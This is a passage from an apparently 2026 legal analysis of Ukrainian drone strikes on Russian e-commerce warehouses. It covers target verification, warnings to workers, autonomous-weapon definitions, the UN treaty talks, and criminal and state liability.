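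Ukraine seems to have had time to verify each warehouse. Meduza's count of 23 warehouses works out to about one every day and a half. By contrast, American forces reportedly used AI to help strike roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Buzatu (2026) calculates in *Bombing Clouds* that reviewing even half that number for 15 to 30 minutes each would take 125 to 250 hours of human work. Ukrainian planners were also choosing refineries and other targets, but time pressure would be a poor excuse for not checking a warehouse.

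Each attack also needs current evidence. Davit Khachatryan warns in the Lieber Institute's analysis of the campaign that "repetition begins to substitute for verification". In late August, drones hit a major Wildberries warehouse for the second time in six weeks, according to ABC News' *A Wildberries depot in Russia is hit again and destroyed* (2026). Even if the building had been supplying the army before the first strike, those planning the second needed grounds to believe it still was, or soon would be.

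Michael Schmitt suggests in Just Security that Ukraine may have struck in the early morning because fewer civilians would be present, and that this would have been right. The timing would be a precaution if the planners knew the size of each shift. But darkness also makes drones harder to see and shoot down, so the timing alone does not show the motive. More than 500 people were at work in Chapaevsk that night, and nearby residents are asleep at home during night raids.

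Planners who accept the Red Cross's view of civilian contents would also have to consider narrower methods, such as attacking the lorries that collect the army's goods or disrupting the warehouse's order system with a cyber operation. They should at least have considered using a cyber operation to block parcels bound for a brigade, although Ukraine's operation against Wildberries in August does not show that Ukraine could have done this.

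### Did anyone warn the workers?

Ukraine came closest to a public warning on 22 August, when the Defence Ministry said that after Wildberries' 15 largest hubs "now it's Ozon's turn", according to Meduza. The ministry was confirming a strike that had already hit Chapaevsk, so the statement came too late for the workers there. It may have made other Ozon managers more careful, but it named no place or time. Published accounts of the strikes describe no Ukrainian warning to the staff of a particular warehouse.

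Ukraine could argue that circumstances did not permit a warning, because Russia might have moved air defences to the site or taken the military goods away. That argument is stronger for a warning given a day ahead than for one given in the last half-hour, when Russia usually knew that drones were coming. In Ryazan on 29 July, the alert began at 2:35 and a drone hit the roof at 4:13, according to NeMoskva's *The worst thing is being in a closed space without communication* (2026). A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 245 kilometres in that time. A message to the warehouse at 3:45, 28 minutes before the strike, would have revealed which building was at risk but left Russia little time to act on it.

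A Russian air alert reduces the expected deaths if it reaches the workers, but it does not fulfil Ukraine's duty to warn. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Wildberries warehouse more than 2,000 kilometers inside Russia* (2026) reports that Wildberries evacuated its Yekaterinburg hub before the strike of 7 August. The regional governor said that three drones fell on the roof and nobody was hurt, according to Radio Svoboda. But according to Ruffino's *Russia reports fresh drone strikes on Wildberries logistics hubs* (2026), attacks in Krasnodar and Nevinnomyssk on 22 July injured 15 people, even though Tatyana Kim said that staff had left in advance.

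In Ryazan the alert apparently did not reach the night shift in time. Workers told NeMoskva that the alarm inside the building sounded only after the impact and their phones were in lockers. Two of them thought managers had already taken a group of Korean workers to safety, because nobody saw the group run out with the others. If so, someone at the site knew about the danger early enough to act on it.

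### What the defender owes its own civilians

Article 58 requires each side, to the maximum extent feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians. The lawyer Wayne Jordash made the general point to The Kyiv Independent in 2025 when asked about military gatherings in civilian areas. If the Russian army was routing supplies through Wildberries, it was endangering hundreds of warehouse workers and should have used its own depots where it could.

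According to Just Security, an army can separate its data from civilian data by avoiding commercial data centres that serve civilians, using physically separate ones, or at least avoiding sites that hold health and banking records. South Korea built a dedicated military centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Soldiers' private shopping is harder to separate from civilian trade because no ministry controls it. A specialised marketplace such as Roy.Market could move some of those purchases out of general warehouses.

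The accounts from inside the first two warehouses describe serious failures. The Elektrostal site had held regular drills, but workers and their relatives said supervisors kept people inside or sent them to hand in their barcode scanners. Some workers forced the gates open. One said the fire alarm came late, while the magazine Post- reported that the siren never sounded. A worker at Kotovsk said managers would not let staff leave until they had finished their tasks. Many of these claims come from anonymous posts, though the workers in Ryazan also described a late alarm. Wildberries denies the claims, saying that it opened every emergency exit immediately and that the alarms worked on time.

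Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that Ozon later stopped under-18s from taking shifts at its warehouses in Belgorod, Kursk, Bryansk and Ufa. In *No one is particularly angry at Ukraine* (Matrenina, 2026), a Wildberries manager said that the company was reorganising its deliveries around smaller warehouses. This should mean fewer people in each building.

The effect of other changes is unclear. Wildberries banned smartphones inside its warehouses from 3 August, partly to stop staff from filming air defences, according to Meduza's *Wildberries bans employees from bringing smartphones into warehouses* (2026). Staff may still carry basic phones without cameras, which can receive a call telling them to leave but probably not app alerts.

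Article 58 binds Russia, not Wildberries, so Russia has to make sure that companies protect their workers. If it fails to, Article 51(8) still requires Ukraine to meet its own duties, but the failure affects what Ukraine should expect. Before the first raid, planners could hardly have foreseen that managers would keep people inside a burning building, but they could foresee it once the workers' accounts appeared on 19 July.

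### How old is the evidence when the drone arrives?

A check made at launch can be hours old by the time the drone reaches its target. Yekaterinburg is about 1,700 kilometres from the border, a distance that takes a drone 8.5 hours at 200 kilometres an hour and more than 11 hours at 150. Kotovsk is about 360 kilometres from the border, according to DW, so even at 150 kilometres an hour a drone could get there in under two and a half hours. How much the delay matters depends on what the planners checked.

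| What the planners checked | How long it is likely to stay true | After an 8.5-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a warehouse | Years | Almost certainly still true |
| The warehouse regularly supplies the army | Weeks or months | Probably still true |
| A particular army order is inside | Hours or days | The order may have left |
| A certain number of people are inside | Until the next shift change | The number may be very different |

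Suppose that supply arrangements last 60 days on average and can end at any moment. The chance that one ends during an 8.5-hour flight is 0.6% (1 − e^(−8.5/1440)). If the intelligence was already two weeks old at launch, the chance that the arrangement has ended by the time of impact is about 21%, almost all of it due to the delay before launch. A consignment that stays for two days on average has a 16% chance of leaving during the flight.

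A long flight does little to weaken good evidence of regular military use. It weakens the estimate of civilian harm more, because 8.5 hours is about the length of a working shift, and the number of civilians at the site may change in that time.

Information about where people are can be out of date within minutes. Truth Hounds' *Out of Control* (2026) studies Russian long-range attacks on moving targets, starting with the cruise missile that hit a restaurant in Kramatorsk on 27 June 2023, killing 13 people and injuring 60. Russia claimed to have hit a temporary command post. Even if officers had met there, they could have left before a slow drone sent instead crossed the front line.

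The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, may be the deadliest recent example of an attack based on outdated target data. It killed about 120 children in February 2026, at the start of the American-Israeli war on Iran. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

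The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

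At Minab, the target data was reportedly wrong before anyone fired. More accurate guidance would not have corrected that error and would only have made the weapon more certain to hit the school. Because Minab was not a drone strike on logistics, it is not evidence of how well drones find or recognise warehouses.

### What is feasible without a link?

In Article 57, "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. Artillery is lawful even though nobody can call back a shell. An attacker could likewise argue that it breaks no rule by failing to stop a drone out of contact, because it cannot do so.

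The comparison with artillery is weak for long flights. A shell usually lands within a couple of minutes, but a long-range drone can fly for hours, during which the attacker may learn that its intelligence about a distant warehouse was wrong. Article 57 also covers the decision to use a drone without a link, because it requires planners to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm where they can. If a working link was available at an acceptable cost, they would need a military reason for leaving it out.

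Ukraine fits satellite terminals to some middle-strike drones that cost about $5,000, and its operators have steered some long-range models by video. But a link that works over Crimea may fail over the Urals, and a drone that transmits may be easier for the enemy to find.

An abort command would need much less data than live video. In principle, a drone could carry a receive-only radio and turn away when it picks up a coded signal. Jamming could block that signal, but the drone could also have a time limit that needs no signal, so that if headwinds delayed it, it would not arrive after a much larger day shift had started work.

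Where neither is practicable, planners need evidence before launch that will probably still be true on impact, and they should allow for the largest number of people likely to be inside. An army order due to leave in six hours is not a suitable target for a drone that will take eight and a half hours to arrive.

Removing the link also removes the people who might notice a mistake and turn the drone away. The duty to call off an attack applies to those who carry it out as well as those who planned it, so a pilot who sees a playground where the map shows a loading yard must turn the drone away.

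### Why a camera cannot see use

A camera can show that a building is a warehouse or that a vehicle is a lorry, but not who will receive the goods. A warehouse that forwards motors to a brigade can look identical from the air to one next door that sells them to hobbyists.

Suppose that 5% of a company's warehouses supply the army and that all its warehouses look alike. Even if software recognises these warehouses with perfect accuracy, the chance that any given one supplies the army is still 5%. Reducing recognition errors does not help, because the uncertainty is about whom the warehouse supplies.

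Visible military activity would help identify warehouses that supply the army. If army lorries stood outside 30% of those warehouses at any given time and outside 2% of the others, seeing a lorry would raise the chance that a warehouse supplied the army from 5% to 44%. An analyst could combine the picture with other intelligence, but a drone attacking on the picture alone would hit civilian warehouses more often than military ones.

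Recognition is much more useful against objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers, because identifying the object largely settles its status. It is least useful against data centres, because a picture of the roof doesn't show what is being processed inside. Buzatu points out that cloud companies can move work between sites and that outsiders can't easily tell what a given site is processing at any moment.

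An attacker therefore has to establish the military use of a warehouse or data centre from other intelligence, and must presume the site is civilian if doubt remains. People can do this before launch when the target is a fixed site, but a drone that chose warehouses for itself from camera images could not.

### What onboard checks could prevent

Autonomy could still make some attacks less harmful, most simply by reducing misses. Ozon and Wildberries have neighbouring warehouses in many places. After a drone alert at Zelenodolsk, it was unclear which company's building was the target, according to GDN Online's *Russian e-retailer Ozon says Ukrainian drone alert forces it to evacuate Tatarstan*. A drone whose sideways error has a standard deviation of 100 metres has about a 7% chance of straying more than 150 metres towards the neighbour. Halving the standard deviation cuts that chance to about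 0.1%.

A drone could also carry out its own checks near the target and abort if one failed. It could compare the building below with a stored picture, reject a position fix that was too old, or look for a crowd with a thermal camera. These checks can disprove some of the planners' assumptions, for example by showing a playground where they expected loading bays. Finding the loading bays would confirm that the drone had reached the right building, but not that the warehouse supplies the army.

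If the checks aborted one in ten of the attacks that should have gone ahead, the attacker would lose a tenth of its hits. A commander might accept that loss near apartment blocks but not at an isolated depot.

The drone also has to come down somewhere with its warhead. In Ryazan, large crowds ran out of the warehouse towards the woods and the road, and a second drone hit the car park that night. A drone programmed to crash in the nearest open space could kill the people who had just escaped. Planners would have to choose a crash site likely to stay empty.

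Fire Point's chief executive says a person makes the final decision when an FP-1 attacks. If that person decides only before launch, nobody can react to anything the drone's camera captures near the target.

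## What limits exist on autonomous weapons, and who answers for an unlawful strike?

A person who approves a target before launch has chosen it, even if the drone then flies for eight hours out of contact. Under most definitions, a drone that only carries out that choice is not an autonomous weapon. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so general international humanitarian law governs them as it governs artillery and missiles. If a strike is unlawful, the people who ordered it may be guilty of a war crime, and their state may owe compensation.

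### Are these drones autonomous weapon systems?

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, similarly defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

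A third definition appears in the report that the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator.

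| Type of attack | Red Cross | US directive | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to fixed coordinates | No | No | No |
| Lock-on after a person picks the object | No | No, semi-autonomous | No, unless the drone can also pick targets itself |
| Search of an area, with a person approving each target | No, if the person really decides | Depends on whether the software can attack without approval | Depends on whether the software can attack without approval |
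| Search of an area without human approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the public evidence, the drones that hit the Wildberries and Ozon warehouses belong in the first row, because people chose the buildings and any onboard software only helped the drones reach them.

The word "capable" in the UN group's definition matters most for the drones on the roads to Crimea. A Hornet may attack without an operator's approval on one flight and wait for approval on the next. On a literal reading of the Red Cross's definition, it is an autonomous weapon only on the first flight, but under the UN group's definition it is one on both. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, confirmed before the report's adoption that capability was decisive, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

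He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. Planners who send a drone against a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves, but if they program it to look for trucks, the drone selects which truck to hit. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where the software had to find the propane tanks, is a borderline case. If the software was looking for anything shaped like a propane tank, the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the chair's explanation. A Russian lawyer could reply that the tanks at one named station are a specific group.

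In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, legal scholar Aurel Sari also sees a problem with the phrase "a combination … operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded equipment that only helps a weapon incidentally. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could feed data into an attack. The reconnaissance drones that the 422nd Regiment pairs with its Bulavas could be included, although they carry no explosives.

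### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Russia and Ukraine, but the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A drone that flies to coordinates should pass such a review if it is accurate enough for its expected targets. If a drone uses recognition software, reviewers would need to know the software's false-alarm rate in the traffic where the drone will search for targets, so the same software could pass for one road but not another.

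Frequent updates make the review harder, especially if units can retrain the software themselves, as Kronshtadt's system allows. A review of the factory version is little evidence of how a version retrained at the front last week will behave. The UN group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

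If EJIL: Talk! is right about the broad definition, states might also have to review sensors and data-processing tools that are not weapons themselves. Sari doubts that the negotiators clearly intended this.

Article 36 does not provide for outside inspection or require states to publish the conclusions of their weapons reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what false-alarm rate, if any, Ukraine or Russia considered acceptable.

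### National policies on human control

The American directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers in urgent cases. It is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or any other country.

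Russia accepts in principle that people must control such weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That position does not rule out the V2U, the Russian drone in which Ukrainian technicians found no equipment for operator control. Russia could argue that whoever chose the area and loaded the target types had exercised control.

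Most public information about Ukraine's policy comes from its military units and manufacturers. The Azov Corps, for example, has a rule that operators decide whether to attack. But Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets. A corps can quickly drop such a rule if jamming starts to cut the links between operators and drones, whereas a treaty commitment would be harder to abandon.

### What the Geneva drafts would limit

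The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its December 2025 draft was a list of elements for a possible agreement. The main ones were:

- States must not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires.
- People should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself.
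- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.
- States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The last phrase is ambiguous. If "military objects" means military objectives, the limit repeats existing law, which already forbids attacks on anything else. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) read the phrase as limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC criticised the removal of the restriction from the July draft and asked states to restore it.

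The Red Cross reasoned that an object's nature, unlike its use, rarely changes between programming and impact. A missile launcher remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The Red Cross also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubted that software could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

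The final September text was weaker than supporters of a treaty had hoped. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes, some of which deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep paragraph 36, on the human role. According to the chair's summary, the adopted text still required control and human judgement.

States interpret that requirement differently. Turkey joined the consensus but put on record that human judgement does not mean constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised. It also insisted that the text created no new legal obligations. On Turkey's reading, choosing a road and a class of vehicle in advance could satisfy the requirement.

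### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

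The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that more than 70 states considered the draft elements from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) a good enough basis for negotiations.

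The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) operates by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to draft an "instrument". States will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted.

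Both sides had reason to be dissatisfied, although Russia lost less. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

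China was less confrontational than Russia. It welcomed the group's report in September and asked for a new mandate acceptable to everyone. But the ban it proposed in a 2022 working paper was narrow, covering only autonomous weapons with a combination of extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Ukraine, like every other party to the convention, did not block the November compromise.

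Treaty supporters have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution backing further work towards new rules. The United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states, but supporters could use their majority to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and it would not be bound by a treaty it refused to join.

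### Would any of this have changed the strikes?

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have restricted the warehouse campaign, because the drones used in it do not appear to select their own targets. Article 52(2) and the duty to verify targets already limit what planners may send them to attack. The treaty proposals would have had more effect on strikes on the roads.

| Proposal | Warehouse strikes | Road strikes |
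|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | No change, since people chose the buildings | Large effect if someone must approve each target, little on Turkey's reading |
| Only objects that are military by nature | No change for drones sent to coordinates | Software could still attack launchers, but not commercial trucks or ordinary fuel tankers |
| Limits on area and duration | No change | Could keep searching drones off roads with mostly civilian traffic |
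| Limit on the number of attacks | No change | Little effect, since each drone can attack only once |
| Ban on targeting people | No change | Little effect, since the software looks for vehicles |

Limiting where drones can operate could protect people even if the software doesn't improve. Keeping drones to roads where more of the traffic is military would avoid many errors, because fewer of the vehicles they might misidentify would be civilian.

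The Red Cross's restriction would be the most disruptive for Ukraine, because software could no longer choose which fuel tankers to attack. Operators could still use lock-on to attack a tanker if their intelligence showed it carried military fuel. The restriction would also have covered the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, if the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon. The reported "Terminator mode" test near Chasiv Yar is the clearest case that a ban on targeting people would have stopped.

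None of these limits is likely to become binding soon. The expert group has until 2028. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that have accepted it.

### When is an unlawful strike a war crime?

A strike can violate IHL without anyone being guilty of a crime, because criminal law also requires a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Two of the war crimes in that treaty cover attacks on warehouses, vehicles and data centres.

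One war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilian objects. The prosecutor does not have to prove any damage, so the crime could be complete even if air defences shot down every drone. Proving that the accused meant to attack something civilian is harder. Ukrainian planners certainly meant to hit the warehouses, but if they honestly believed that a building was being used to forward parts to the army, they did not mean to hit a civilian object. Careless checking would breach the duty to verify targets, but the planners might still lack criminal intent.

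A mistake about the law is treated differently from a mistake about the facts, and is usually no defence. Suppose a planner knew that a warehouse sold only to the public but thought its tax payments made it a lawful target. His lawyer could still argue that "military objective" is a legal concept, so a planner who misunderstood it did not intend to attack a civilian object. A court would have good reason to resist that argument, because accepting it would reward commanders for getting bad legal advice.

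The other crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. This is narrower than the IHL rule on proportionality because the harm must be clearly excessive and the accused must have known that it would be. A footnote in the Court's official Elements of Crimes, which guide its judges, adds that the accused must have made that value judgement personally, on the information available at the time, so it is not enough that a reasonable commander would have made it.

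Knowledge is also a demanding standard. The Court's judges have interpreted its general rule on intent as requiring virtual certainty that a consequence will follow, so awareness of a serious risk is not enough. In the earlier example of a warehouse with 400 workers, the planners expected a one-in-four chance of eight deaths. They would have known that they were risking lives, but not that anyone would die. They would, however, have been nearly certain of destroying the stock, so the dispute over whether civilian goods inside a military objective count matters here too.

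### When software makes the mistake

Suppose a drone searching a road mistakes a bread van for an army truck and kills the driver. The commander wanted to hit army trucks, so he did not intentionally direct an attack at the van, and he did not know that this drone would hit one. The programmer may have written poor software, but she did not choose to attack anyone. The error may therefore fit neither crime.

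Commanders can be liable for crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing, a lower standard than actual knowledge. But a drone cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not cover the strike on the bread van unless a person under the commander's authority committed one. Without such a crime, the commander has only failed to prevent an accident.

The case changes if the commander knows the error rate. In the earlier road example, a drone that attacked the first vehicle its software marked had roughly an even chance of hitting a civilian one. If the commander sends 20 such drones, he should expect to hit about ten civilian vehicles, and the chance of hitting none is less than one in a million (0.486^20). He is then virtually certain of causing civilian harm, and a prosecutor could argue that the harm was clearly excessive.

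The strength of that argument depends on what counts as one attack. A court would find an even chance for each drone examined separately, but near certainty for the raid as a whole. The treaty's reference to the "overall" advantage gives some support for considering the whole raid, though a defence lawyer would point out that the drones flew to different roads and searched for targets independently.

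Commanders have a perverse incentive not to ask for test results, because a prosecutor could use what they learned against them. Compulsory testing, which the UN group's drafts included, would make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over attacks on Zagreb with Orkan rockets carrying cluster munitions. The rockets were too inaccurate at that range to hit specific targets, and the judges treated firing them into a crowded city as an attack on civilians. A court might reason similarly about a commander who released drones onto a busy highway with recognition software that often misidentified targets. A single mistake by software that usually works would be much weaker evidence of intent.

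The software's role in the Zaporizhzhia attack may hardly matter, because a person apparently chose the petrol station, and a prosecutor could ask whether that person knew it was civilian. The drone's later failure to steer around a building would not change that decision.

### The warrants over Ukraine's power grid

The ICC's nearest precedent concerns Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian power stations and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. In March 2024 its judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they added Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff.

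All four are accused of both war crimes and a crime against humanity. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive for any installation that might have been a military objective. A prosecutor can therefore plead the two war crimes as alternatives when the status of a dual-use object is uncertain.

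The same approach could work for a strike on a warehouse or data centre, with a prosecutor charging the officials who planned the campaign instead of the crews who launched the drones. Public statements about retaliation or economic pressure would help show the officials' aims, but not what they knew about each building.

The comparison has limits. Cutting power to millions of people in winter causes foreseeable suffering, far greater than the destruction of a parcel depot would cause. A warrant also requires only reasonable grounds, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. None of the allegations has been tested at trial, and the Court cannot try anyone who stays in Russia.

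### Which strikes could the Court hear?

The ICC can generally hear cases about crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals. Ukraine accepted the Court's jurisdiction by special declarations in 2014 and 2015 and became a member on 1 January 2025. Russia is not a member, but the Court can prosecute Russians for crimes in Ukraine. It therefore has jurisdiction over Russian attacks on Nova Poshta depots, the data centres in Kyiv and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

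The International Criminal Court would normally have jurisdiction over Ukraine's strikes on Russian warehouses, because the suspects would be nationals of a member state. But when Ukraine joined the Court, it made a declaration under Article 124 of the Rome Statute, which lets a new member temporarily reject the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes. The declaration covers war crimes allegedly committed by Ukrainian nationals and lasts seven years, to the end of 2031, unless Ukraine withdraws it earlier.

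On its face, the declaration prevents the Court from trying a Ukrainian commander for war crimes over the strikes on Kotovsk or Simferopol. It does not cover crimes against humanity, and it would not protect a foreign volunteer in Ukraine's forces who helped attack Simferopol, which is on Ukrainian territory. Lawyers disagree about how it fits with the earlier declarations, which accepted the Court's jurisdiction without an end date, and about whether a state may exempt its own nationals while leaving its enemy's open to prosecution.

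The declaration does not make any strike lawful. Ukrainian courts can still try Ukrainian soldiers, and other countries' courts may be able to if their laws allow it. Russia has opened its own case, but trials there would have little credibility abroad, especially if held without the accused present.

The Court has no obvious route to Iran's strikes on Amazon. Neither Iran nor the United Arab Emirates nor Bahrain is a member.

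### What the state owes

Claims against a state avoid much of the difficulty with intent. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". If Russian soldiers launch a drone, Russia is responsible for where it goes, whether a person or software made the final decision.

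The state is still responsible only if it broke a rule. IHL requires feasible precautions, and a drone can hit the wrong vehicle even after its users have taken them. The family of the driver in the bread van would have a strong claim if the army had never tested its software in civilian traffic, but might have none if the army had tested it thoroughly and it failed because of a fault nobody could have found.

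It is often harder to find a court that can hear a case than to establish a violation. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs both sides' consent, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has given it general authority to rule on breaches of IHL. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about Russian attacks after 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Ukraine is still a party, so relatives of the workers killed at Kotovsk could try to sue it there, but they would first have to show that people inside Russia were within Ukraine's jurisdiction.

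Ukrainian victims have a more promising route. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims for damage that Russia's unlawful acts have caused on Ukrainian territory since February 2022. In December 2025 more than 30 states and the European Union signed a convention to create a commission that would decide those claims. Successful claims would still need a source of funding.

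That system covers damage from Russian strikes but not Ukrainian ones. Nova Poshta could seek compensation for a destroyed sorting centre, but a trader whose stock burned at Elektrostal could not, even if the strike was unlawful. By contrast, Eritrea and Ethiopia set up a claims commission after their border war that heard cases against both governments and in 2009 awarded each country more than $160 million.
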